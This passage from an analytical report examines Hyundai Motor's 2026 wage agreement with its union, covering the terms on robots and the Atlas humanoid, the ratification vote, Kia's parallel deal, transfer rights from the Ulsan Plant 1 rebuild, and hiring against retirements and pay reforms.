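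The first term states an opinion and does not commit the union to accepting any particular robot, but it marks a change in the union's public position. In January the union had called Atlas unwelcome whatever the circumstances. Financial News translated the August wording as an agreement that the new technologies were "unavoidable for survival", which is close to what President Lee Jae Myung had told the union in January. The Korean Metal Workers' Union had already denied that its Hyundai branch opposed robots as such.

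Reports differ on what information Hyundai has to share. The Korea Times quoted the company as promising information on "new projects and their implementation processes". Under that wording, Hyundai might argue that an Atlas robot on an existing line was just new equipment rather than a new project. iNews24's Korean report lists both new businesses (*sinsaeop*) and new technologies (*singisul*), and the second category would clearly include the robot.

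The fourth term, "institutional reform", could turn out to be a concession by the union. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, describes it as improving "labor systems". The phrase might refer to the wage system, which the two sides had already agreed to study, or to the slow negotiations over how many people each line needs, which Hyundai would have good reason to shorten before it installed robots. The reports do not specify which reforms the negotiators meant.

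### What the terms would mean for a robot at Ulsan

Suppose that in 2028 Hyundai decided to have Atlas sequence parts on an existing line at Ulsan, where people now do that work.

The August terms, as reported, would not require the union's consent. The union could argue that Hyundai cannot respond "jointly" to change if it acts alone, but the promise of a joint response concerns changes in the industry and does not mention individual decisions about equipment. Korean courts have been reluctant to find a veto over management decisions even in clauses that explicitly require a union's agreement, so they would be unlikely to find one in this phrase.

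The terms include no maximum number of robots, no earliest date for introducing them and no list of tasks reserved for people. Hyundai could keep its promise to share information and still introduce Atlas as quickly as the technology allowed.

There is also no reported ban on **dismissals** caused by robots. In June, the union insisted that Hyundai must not use AI as a tool to replace workers, according to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*. That would have gone further than a ban on dismissals, because it would also have stopped Hyundai from giving a retiree's job to a robot. The August deal includes 500 new hires, but that does not guarantee the jobs of existing workers.

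The reported terms contain no remedy either. If the union learned about the Ulsan plan from a newspaper, it could accuse Hyundai of breaking its promise, but it would have to enforce the agreement by ordinary means, such as a lawsuit or an opinion from a labour relations commission. A breach would be difficult to prove, because Hyundai could claim to have been transparent whether it told the union two years or two weeks before the robots arrived. Hyundai could also withhold details as business secrets, and the reported wording does not settle whether that would be acceptable.

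The union would have to rely on its existing rights on all four points. The 2026 round was about wages, and the reported terms do not amend the collective agreement, so Article 41, which requires a joint decision on matters affecting employment, appears to remain in force. Hyundai would still have to take the Ulsan plan to the Employment Stability Committee.

The new promise could be useful alongside the older Article 41, which, as quoted in the press, sets no deadline for bringing a plan to the committee. If the company now has to report its progress, the union would have more time to work out how many jobs are at stake and what to ask for in return. Under the labour ministry's draft guidance, a company document with a date and a list of tasks would also help the union show that job security had become a subject for bargaining.

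The information could also cover the Metaplant in Georgia. Article 41 gives the union almost no say over robots there, but the reported promise on new technologies is not limited to Korea. Regular reports on how Atlas performs in Georgia would be useful to the union, since Hyundai would probably use the same results to justify bringing the robot to Ulsan.

The union took some risk by calling robotics essential. If a court considered whether the union had abused its right to refuse consent under Article 41, Hyundai could argue that the union had recognised the need for robots and then rejected every one. That argument would be weaker if the union had objected to a specific plan, for example because Hyundai had not arranged other work for the people on the line.

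### The members' vote

The union put the deal to its 39,638 members on 31 August. Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, reported the full count:

| | Votes | Share of ballots |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 19,183 | 61.55% |
| Against | 11,914 | 38.23% |
| Invalid | 69 | 0.22% |
| **Total** | **31,166** | **100%** |

Another 8,472 members did not vote, so turnout was 78.63 percent. Supporters made up 48.4 percent of all members, which was enough to ratify the deal. Members were clearly less enthusiastic than in June, when about 94 percent voted on strike action and 86.65 percent of all members backed it.

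Members voted on pay, hiring, retirement and technology as one package, so the count does not show what they thought of the technology terms. The result was also typical of recent years. Members approved the 2022 deal with 61.9 percent and the 2023 deal with 58.8 percent, long before Hyundai announced its plan for Atlas. If many members had wanted to punish their leaders for failing to win a veto over robots, support would probably have been lower than in those years, although the money in the package could have offset such a protest.

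### Competing interpretations

Hyundai emphasised the first of the four terms. Edaily published the company's account on the morning of the deal under a headline about labour and management agreeing on the need for physical AI and robotics. That emphasis suited Hyundai, which was promoting Atlas to investors and had spent the summer answering reports of a strike against it.

The Investor described the same terms as an agreement on "job security related to artificial intelligence and robots". That is too generous, because the article lists only the shared view of robotics, the promise to share developments and a promise to manage the transition together, none of which guarantees jobs. The phrase is closer to what the union had asked for.

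함 (2026), in *현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합…'파업 손실' 털고 미래차 전환 속도*, made the more modest claim that the deal was significant because it put a joint response to changes in manufacturing into writing. This improved on Hyundai's position in early June, when it told the union that existing laws were sufficient. The union can now at least ask for progress reports without first having to show that the subject belongs in the talks. 권 (2026), in *현대차 노사 임협 잠정합의···성과금 400%+1270만원*, also expected the two sides to keep discussing the industry's transition.

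In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) offer another interpretation, that the deal is a trade in which the company gains automation and the union gains employment. They argue that Hyundai needed a way to introduce robots without provoking fears about jobs, while the union needed protection against a sudden loss of work more than it needed to stop automation.

This is a plausible account of what each side wanted, but it overstates what they exchanged. The reported terms do not waive the joint decision that Article 41 requires, so Hyundai did not gain permission to install any robots in Korea. The union did not get an employment guarantee, and the 500 hires are few compared with the more than 2,000 production workers who retire each year, according to the same article. Both sides postponed the difficult part of the trade until there is a specific robot to negotiate over.

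Less is known about how the union's leaders understood the technology terms. Critics inside the union had already attacked them over a related deal, the late-June agreement to rebuild Ulsan Plant 1, calling its terms "a step back from Kia", Herald Business reported. That complaint was about the rebuilding and what would happen to the workers there, so it is not evidence of opposition to the August wording on robots. It does show that Hyundai's members judged their own union by what Kia's had won.

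### Kia's agreement of the same day

Kia's negotiators reached a tentative agreement on 25 August, a few hours after Hyundai's. They signed a separate agreement on employment stability, which Financial News' *Kia reaches tentative wage agreement for sixth straight year* (2026) linked to the prevention of serious industrial accidents. According to iNews24, Kia and its union would respond jointly to the industry's transition, strengthen the company's competitiveness, and try to ensure that this led to job security.

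Kia's members were due to vote on 28 August. All five major Korean carmakers had concluded their talks by 7 September, with Hyundai the last, according to Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Wage Settlement* (2026). Kia's deal must therefore have taken effect too.

Unlike the reported Hyundai terms, Kia's agreement makes job security an explicit aim. However, a promise to make efforts is weak, because a company can try and fail without breaking it. The order of the terms also matters, because if competitiveness produces job security, Kia can defend a robot that replaces people by arguing that it keeps the company strong and protects everyone else's job. The union could reply that the people replaced are no more secure, and the reported wording does not resolve that disagreement.

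Kia's union had demanded mandatory consultation on new technology and a guarantee of total employment. The reported deal provides only for a joint response to new technology and an effort to protect total employment. The reports of Kia's deal do not mention a duty to share information, which Hyundai's union obtained.

Hyundai's promise of early notice is probably more useful to a worker who sequences parts than a general commitment to job security, as long as Article 41 backs it. Early notice of a plan lets the union act on it in the Employment Stability Committee, while the worker would not learn from a general commitment that a robot was coming.

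The comparison with Kia also suggests that opening the collective agreement in 2027 may not be enough for Hyundai's union to win a strict rule on robots. iNews24 described Kia's 2026 round as wage and collective bargaining, while Hyundai's covered wages only. Kia's union could therefore renegotiate its collective agreement, but it reportedly got only a side agreement in general language. The two unions ended up with similar terms on technology, although only Hyundai's went on strike. An open agreement would let Hyundai's union negotiate a strict rule, but the union would still have to want it enough to give up something else.

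### From September to December 2026

Most of the publicly reported steps after the vote came from management. Lee reported that the group's training centre for Atlas in Georgia was in full operation by 22 September. In October the group set up an RX Business Strategy Team to oversee its robotics strategy worldwide and was speeding up its plans to mass-produce and sell Atlas, according to *Hyundai creates RX team to accelerate Atlas humanoid robot production* (Tsai, 2026). In November it extended the plan to a semiconductor maker, 권 reported.

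These steps seem to be the sort of progress on new businesses and technologies that Hyundai promised to share. It is unclear whether the union heard about them before the press did. The reported terms also do not make clear whether Hyundai Motor Company must pass on plans made elsewhere in Hyundai Motor Group. The union bargains with the carmaker, but Boston Dynamics makes the robot and the group directs the strategy. If the group decides where Atlas will go and informs the carmaker late, the carmaker could share everything it knows and still leave the union with little warning.

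By early December the two sides do not seem to have announced a joint body on robots or a trial of Atlas in a Korean plant. The union does not seem to have published demands on robots for 2027 either, but it would be early to expect them, since its delegates adopted the 2026 list in April.

The collective agreement is due for renegotiation in 2027, and the union can then seek changes to Article 41 itself. It could ask for a deadline for Hyundai to present a plan, a rule on trials that move no workers, or a procedure for deadlocks. These changes would address weaknesses that the August terms leave in place, and the union could seek them without opposing robots in principle.

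The union may not want to rely on a promise of further talks, given what happened with the retirement age. In their September 2025 deal, Hyundai and the union agreed to keep discussing a later retirement age in preparation for possible changes to the law, according to Asia Business Daily's *Base Pay Raised by 100,000 Won*. A year later they still disagreed, and the retirement age was one of the main issues behind the strikes. The August 2026 deal again made a later retirement age depend on a change in the law.

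The union will also have to weigh a rule on robots against pay. The negotiators postponed the dispute over the regular bonus to the same talks in 2027, and members have already shown that they will strike over pay. Hyundai could offer more on the bonus in exchange for leaving Article 41 unchanged.

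## What was agreed about jobs, transfers and pay

The agreed terms on transfers, hiring, retirement and pay mostly don't mention robots, but they affect members' work and income more than the technology terms do. In 2026 Hyundai promised to hire 500 production workers, to give people at a plant it is demolishing priority for other jobs, and to raise the retirement age if the law changes. It did not promise to employ any particular number of people in Korea.

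### Rebuilding Ulsan Plant 1 and Line 42

On 26 June, before the strikes, Hyundai and the union agreed on the most detailed job terms of the year. The terms cover how to move workers out of Ulsan Plant 1, which makes the Ioniq 5 and Kona electric cars, and Line 42, which makes the Porter small truck. Hyundai will then demolish both and build a more automated factory on the site.

The two sides had already accepted the rebuilding in broad terms in special agreements in 2022 and 2025. Staffing was still unsettled and went to the Employment Stability Committee. The committee held its fifth and sixth sessions on 24 and 25 June, and the two sides concluded the deal a day later, Herald Economy reported.

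Demolition is due to start in September 2027. Rebuilding should take about 40 months, so the new factory would open around the beginning of 2031. During its business planning for 2027, Hyundai will decide "in consultation with the union" when to stop making the current models.

The technical workers at both sites will get priority in three rounds of regular transfers to other lines. Hyundai will also suspend some of its usual transfer rules for them, including the rule that they must have spent two years in their current department. Those who want to move to the new electric-vehicle plant at Ulsan will also get priority, as far as conditions at that plant allow.

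When the rebuilt factory opens, people who worked at Plant 1 and Line 42 can ask to return and will again have priority. If too few of them do, Hyundai will fill the gap with transfers and new hires. Their return depends on the new factory's operating plan, which will determine the number of jobs. For example, if 1,000 people wanted to return and the automated factory needed 600, then 600 of them would get jobs ahead of applicants from other plants, and the other 400 would have to stay where they were.

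Age further limits the right to return. Workers born from 1966 to 1968 have the highest priority for transfers, but all of them will reach the current retirement age of 60 by the end of 2028, so none could return in 2031 unless the retirement age rose first. The oldest turn 60 in 2026, so their priority helps them only if a transfer round takes place before they retire or covers retirees whom Hyundai rehires.

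The deal is more valuable to workers in their forties. They have a good chance of moving to another job at Ulsan and get priority for jobs at the new factory, without being dismissed first.

### What the rebuilding deal left open

The deal leaves open what happens to union members during the 40 months if there is no work for them elsewhere. The two sides postponed their dispute over whether members would get paid leave throughout or have to move to other plants. They also put off choosing models for the rebuilt factory and allocating seat production.

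Some members objected that their leaders had settled too quickly. The union won the right to strike on 25 June and signed the deal the next day, before using that right to press for better terms. The critics also wanted a separate vote by the workers concerned, and pointed out that the deal included no staffing levels or hiring plans.

A Hyundai union official told Herald Economy that Kia's deal for a new factory for purpose-built vehicles guaranteed up to two years of paid leave, while Hyundai's deal had fallen back to the level of those for earlier closures of engine and transmission factories. The official expected Hyundai's deal to become the standard for later rebuilding at Ulsan.

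The criticism about paid leave is fair, though two years would still cover only 24 of the 40 months. Whether waiting would have helped is less clear. The union's leaders could reasonably want to secure the transfer rights before a long dispute over pay, and they kept the committee open for the remaining issues. But members had to accept the demolition date without knowing what Hyundai would pay them if it had no work for them.

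The case suggests that, in the committee, the union would probably accept Atlas at Ulsan in principle and bargain over where workers go and who has first choice. The rebuilding also shows how slow the process can be, since about five years will pass between the 2022 agreement and the demolition. Adding a few robots to an existing line would be a much smaller change, so Hyundai would presumably expect a faster answer.

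### Work that stayed in Ulsan

In the autumn, Hyundai and the union also agreed through the committee to reduce the planned transfer of production from Ulsan to the United States to 74,000 vehicles, according to *Hyundai Motor scales back US production shift after union talks* (Byun, 2026). In June they had been discussing roughly 200,000 a year.

The union may not have won the whole reduction through bargaining. On 12 October, two weeks before the deal, Edaily reported that Hyundai planned to move 74,000 Palisade hybrids a year, starting in the second quarter of 2027. By then, the company had either reduced its plan or decided to move the Palisade before the Tucson. If it had decided to move the Palisade first, the dispute over the Tucson could return.

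If the other 126,000 vehicles stay, they matter more for jobs than anything in the August wage deal. Hyundai builds about 1.8 million vehicles a year in Korea with 27,000 manufacturing employees, or around 67 vehicles per employee. At that rate, 126,000 vehicles provide work for about 1,900 people. This is a rough estimate, because some models need more labour than others and plants don't cut staff in exact proportion to output.

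Losing 74,000 vehicles would still bring Korean output down to about 1.73 million, just under the 1.74 million the union regards as the minimum. Edaily reported on 27 October that Hyundai and Kia had promised in their committee deals to preserve domestic production and hire new workers. Hyundai may therefore intend to fill the gap with other models. Edaily also warned that the two promises together could raise the companies' fixed costs.

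Bargaining over individual lines continued after these deals. On 2 November union delegates at Ulsan Plant 5 stopped Hyundai from putting a test version of the G80 hybrid, a Genesis luxury car, onto an assembly line. Hyundai wanted to adjust staffing to the new model's production process. The delegates objected that the company was bringing in the test car before the two sides had finished discussing the change.

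ZDNet Korea reported that the line restarted late the next afternoon, after Hyundai agreed to hold back the test car and negotiate the number of workers. Hyundai counted 24 hours and 25 minutes of lost production and told the line's employees it would not pay them for that time.

The Plant 5 dispute is relevant to a trial of Atlas that moves no workers, although it did not involve humanoids. Hyundai might consider such a trial exempt from a joint decision. The delegates at Plant 5 blocked a single test car before any effect on employment appeared, because they expected staffing changes to follow. They got the talks they wanted within two days, but that does not establish whether they had a legal right to block the car.

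### Five hundred hires against 4,000 retirements

In the August deal, Hyundai promised to hire 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. The hires are meant to fill vacancies left by retirement and staff a new factory, and the union had repeatedly asked for hiring, according to *현대차, 2027~2028년 기술직 500명 채용···노사 잠정 합의* (이, 2026).

If 2,000 people retire each year, the low end of the range 권 and 황 gave, 4,000 would leave over 2027 and 2028 and 500 would join. Hyundai would replace one retiree in eight, and its workforce would shrink by 3,500.

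Earlier promises followed the same pattern. In June 2024 the two sides agreed on 500 extra hires for 2025 and 300 for 2026, on top of 300 they had already agreed for 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *Hyundai Motor, labour union agree to hire 1,100 new plant workers* (2024). Those earlier 300 may be part of the 800 hires in the 2023 deal, so adding up the headline figures from each year could count some people twice. Arranged by the year in which people were due to start, the promises look like this:

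| Year | Retirements, assumed | Hires promised | Change in workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2,000 | 800 | −1,200 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 300 | −1,700 |
| 2027 | 2,000 | 200 | −1,800 |
| 2028 | 2,000 | 300 | −1,700 |
| **Total** | **8,000** | **1,600** | **−6,400** |

The table assumes that Hyundai keeps each promise but hires nobody else, that the retirement age stays at 60, and that nobody leaves for other reasons. The hiring promised in October could make the decline smaller if it is in addition to the 500, but it is unclear whether it is. To keep the workforce from shrinking in 2027 and 2028, Hyundai would have to hire another 3,500 people.

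Union membership has fallen by an average of about 1,700 a year since 2022, close to the yearly losses in the table. The match may be partly a coincidence, but the calculation is at least realistic.

Hyundai rehires some retirees on fixed-term contracts, so the number of people on the lines falls later than the number of regular employees. If 1,000 of each year's 2,000 retirees came back for one year, about 1,000 rehired retirees would be at work at the end of both 2026 and 2028, because each group would replace the one before it. The total number of workers would still fall by 3,500 over those two years. Rehiring would slow the decline only if Hyundai took back a growing share of retirees or kept them longer, and the company could later reduce their number by letting contracts expire.

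A loss of 3,500 employees is about 13 percent of a manufacturing workforce of 27,000. The remaining workers would each have to produce about 15 percent more to keep output the same. Hyundai could achieve some of that increase with conveyors and conventional robots, or outsource work, as it proposed for transmissions at Ulsan. It will also need fewer people while Plant 1 and Line 42 are closed.

Humanoids could later fill part of the gap. If robots worked as fast as people, about 1,750 of them could do the work of 3,500 workers over Hyundai's two shifts, and Hyundai could add them without dismissing anyone. No Atlas robots are scheduled for Korea, so this only indicates how much automation the workforce could absorb through retirement.

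### A later retirement age if the law changes

Hyundai agreed to raise the retirement age if parliament amends the law. Production workers now retire at 60, and The Korea Times reported that the new age could be 65. The company had held out for waiting on the law during the strikes, so the union accepted the company's timing.

The union gained on pay because Hyundai agreed to raise the retirement age without expanding its existing "wage peak" system, according to 최 (2026), in *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*. Under such systems, which many Korean employers use, employees earn less in their last years before retirement. When the retirement age rises, an employer can try to recover the cost by applying the lower pay for longer.

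That promise matters more than the rest of the term, because Hyundai would have to obey a new law anyway. But it leaves the current wage-peak cuts in place, and a law that required or encouraged lower pay for older workers could cause a new dispute about what "expanding" means.

If a change in the law raised the retirement age from 60 to 61 at the start of 2028, hardly anyone would retire that year, and the workforce would shrink by about 1,500 over 2027 and 2028 instead of 3,500. Hyundai would then have fewer vacant positions to automate. It would need to transfer more workers to make room for robots, and transfers require negotiation.

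### Fixed monthly pay

The union demanded a "complete monthly wage system", which would protect members' income if automation shortened their hours. Hyundai moved production workers to monthly salaries in 2012 but still pays for overtime and night work by the hour. The new system would move such allowances into fixed pay.

A hypothetical worker who earns 4 million won a month in fixed pay and 1 million won for overtime and night work would lose 400,000 won a month if automation cut those extra hours by 40 percent. Under the new system, the worker would keep the full 5 million won as long as the fixed salary included all of the old allowances. It might not, since *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026) describes converting only part of the variable pay.

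Newsway reported that a joint task force would discuss when and how to introduce the system, using the results of the study agreed on 8 July, outside advice and examples from foreign carmakers. The final plan would go to the 2027 collective bargaining, according to Edaily's *현대차 노사, 완전월급제 도입 윤관…노사 공동 TFT서 세부안 논의* (2026). A Hyundai official told Lee that nobody should interpret the study "as a decision to adopt the system".

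Kim Pil-soo, the automotive professor at Daelim University, argued that a company with fixed pay can no longer adjust its wage bill as car production rises and falls during the year. Lee Ho-geun, a professor of automotive engineering at Daeduk University, feared that people would work less well if they thought their pay no longer depended on performance.

Kim's point is stronger. Overtime pay rewards time rather than performance, and the assembly line sets much of the pace of work, so moving overtime pay into a salary should make little difference to how hard people work during a normal shift. It could make them less willing to accept extra weekend shifts. Hyundai would also keep paying for overtime it no longer needed, which is what the union wants if robots are the reason the need has fallen.

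Fixed salaries could give Hyundai a stronger reason to leave retirees' positions empty. At present the company saves money when a machine shortens everyone's hours, but with fixed salaries it would save only by employing fewer people. The reform would work better for union members if it came with a rule on staffing levels.

The study probably survived into the August deal, since nobody reported that either side had withdrawn from it, but this is uncertain. Neither Lee's detailed list of the tentative terms nor Choi's summary after the members' vote includes it. Both concentrate on pay, hiring and retirement, and may have left out a study that the two sides had agreed seven weeks earlier. The 2025 deal had already created a joint task force on working hours and the wage system, which could continue the work without a new clause. Even if the study survived, members have only a plan to discuss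 fixed pay in 2027, which gives them no right to receive it.

### The money and the postponed bonus

The ratified pay package for 2026 was well below the union's demands:

| Item | Union's demand | Final deal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly base pay | 149,600 won more | 100,000 won more, including seniority rises |
| Performance pay | 30 percent of net profit | 400 percent of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won |
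| Regular bonus | A rise from 750 to 800 percent | Postponed to 2027 |

Workers also receive 15 company shares and 500,000 won in welfare points, and the summer holiday allowance rises by 200,000 won to 1 million won from 2027. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) put the package's estimated value at 40.84 million won per worker. For the union's 39,638 members, that comes to about 1.6 trillion won, roughly half what the demand for performance pay alone would have cost.

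Members gained 11,000 won more in monthly base pay, 50 percentage points more in performance pay and 2.7 million won more in cash than Hyundai had offered on 8 July, just before the strikes. Hyundai had offered most of this increase before the last night of talks. Its fifth proposal added only 2,000 won a month, 500,000 won in cash and the welfare points to the fourth.

The regular bonus will now be negotiated in 2027, in the same round as the monthly wage system. If the negotiators redesign how Hyundai pays its production workers, they will also have to decide whether the bonus stays separate or becomes part of the fixed salary.

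Hyundai also agreed to withdraw ten provisional asset seizures it had obtained in connection with damages claims over past union activity. The union put their total at 21.37 billion won. The deal provides for further discussions and concessions on dismissed members, but no date for taking anyone back has been reported.

### Which terms had to do with robots

One employment term does address the union's demand about AI. The two sides agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai introduces new businesses, according to GDN Online, which cited an agreement seen by Reuters. This right to consultation on jobs goes further than the information-sharing in Hyundai's summary, and suggests that the union kept more of the July draft than the summary implied. However, the wording covers only "new businesses", so it is again unclear whether the term applies to robots added to an existing line.

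For the other terms, the link to robots is weaker or comes from outside the negotiations:

| Term | Who connected it with automation |
|---|---|
| 500 new workers | The union linked hiring to the shift to new kinds of cars. The idea of a trade for robots comes from 권 and 황. |
| Later retirement | The union cited insecurity about future jobs, but also the wait for the national pension. |
| Fixed monthly pay | Reporters and industry observers. Hyundai's official described it as wage reform. |
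| Rebuilding of Plant 1 and Line 42 | Some union members, who feared that automation in general would cut jobs. |
| Pay and the postponed bonus | Neither side, in the reported statements. |

Headlines often left out these differences. *Hyundai, union reach tentative deal after strike* (Campbell, 2026) described the deal as including "AI-related job protections", which overstates a promise to discuss employment.

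### Automation for the company, jobs for the union?

Hyundai's earlier hiring deal counts against 권 and 황's view that the union gained jobs in exchange for automation. In 2024, well before the group announced its plan for Atlas, the union obtained 800 additional hires over two years. In 2026 it obtained 500. If Hyundai agreed to those 500 in exchange for robots, it conceded fewer hires than it had when it was not asking for robots.

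A better precedent for such a trade is the 2023 package, in which members approved both hypercasting and 800 hires. The 500 jobs in 2026 were also a real concession, because falling sales and further automation gave management reasons to refuse any hiring. But the timing does not suggest an exchange. The two sides had largely agreed on new technology in early July and did not settle the hiring until 24 August, when pay, retirement and the bonus were still under discussion.

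Critics on the left thought the union had gained very little. The World Socialist Web Site's *Hyundai autoworkers’ union in South Korea imposes sellout contract* (2026) accused it of isolating workers at different companies from one another when they faced similar attacks on their wages and conditions. "Sellout" is too harsh for a deal that raised pay and was approved by a majority of voters, but the hiring figures support the complaint that the union did not protect the number of jobs.

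The union did more for jobs in the Employment Stability Committee than in the wage talks. In the committee, it obtained the transfer rights at Plant 1 and Line 42 and a smaller move of production to the United States. The smaller move may preserve almost four times as many jobs as the August deal creates.
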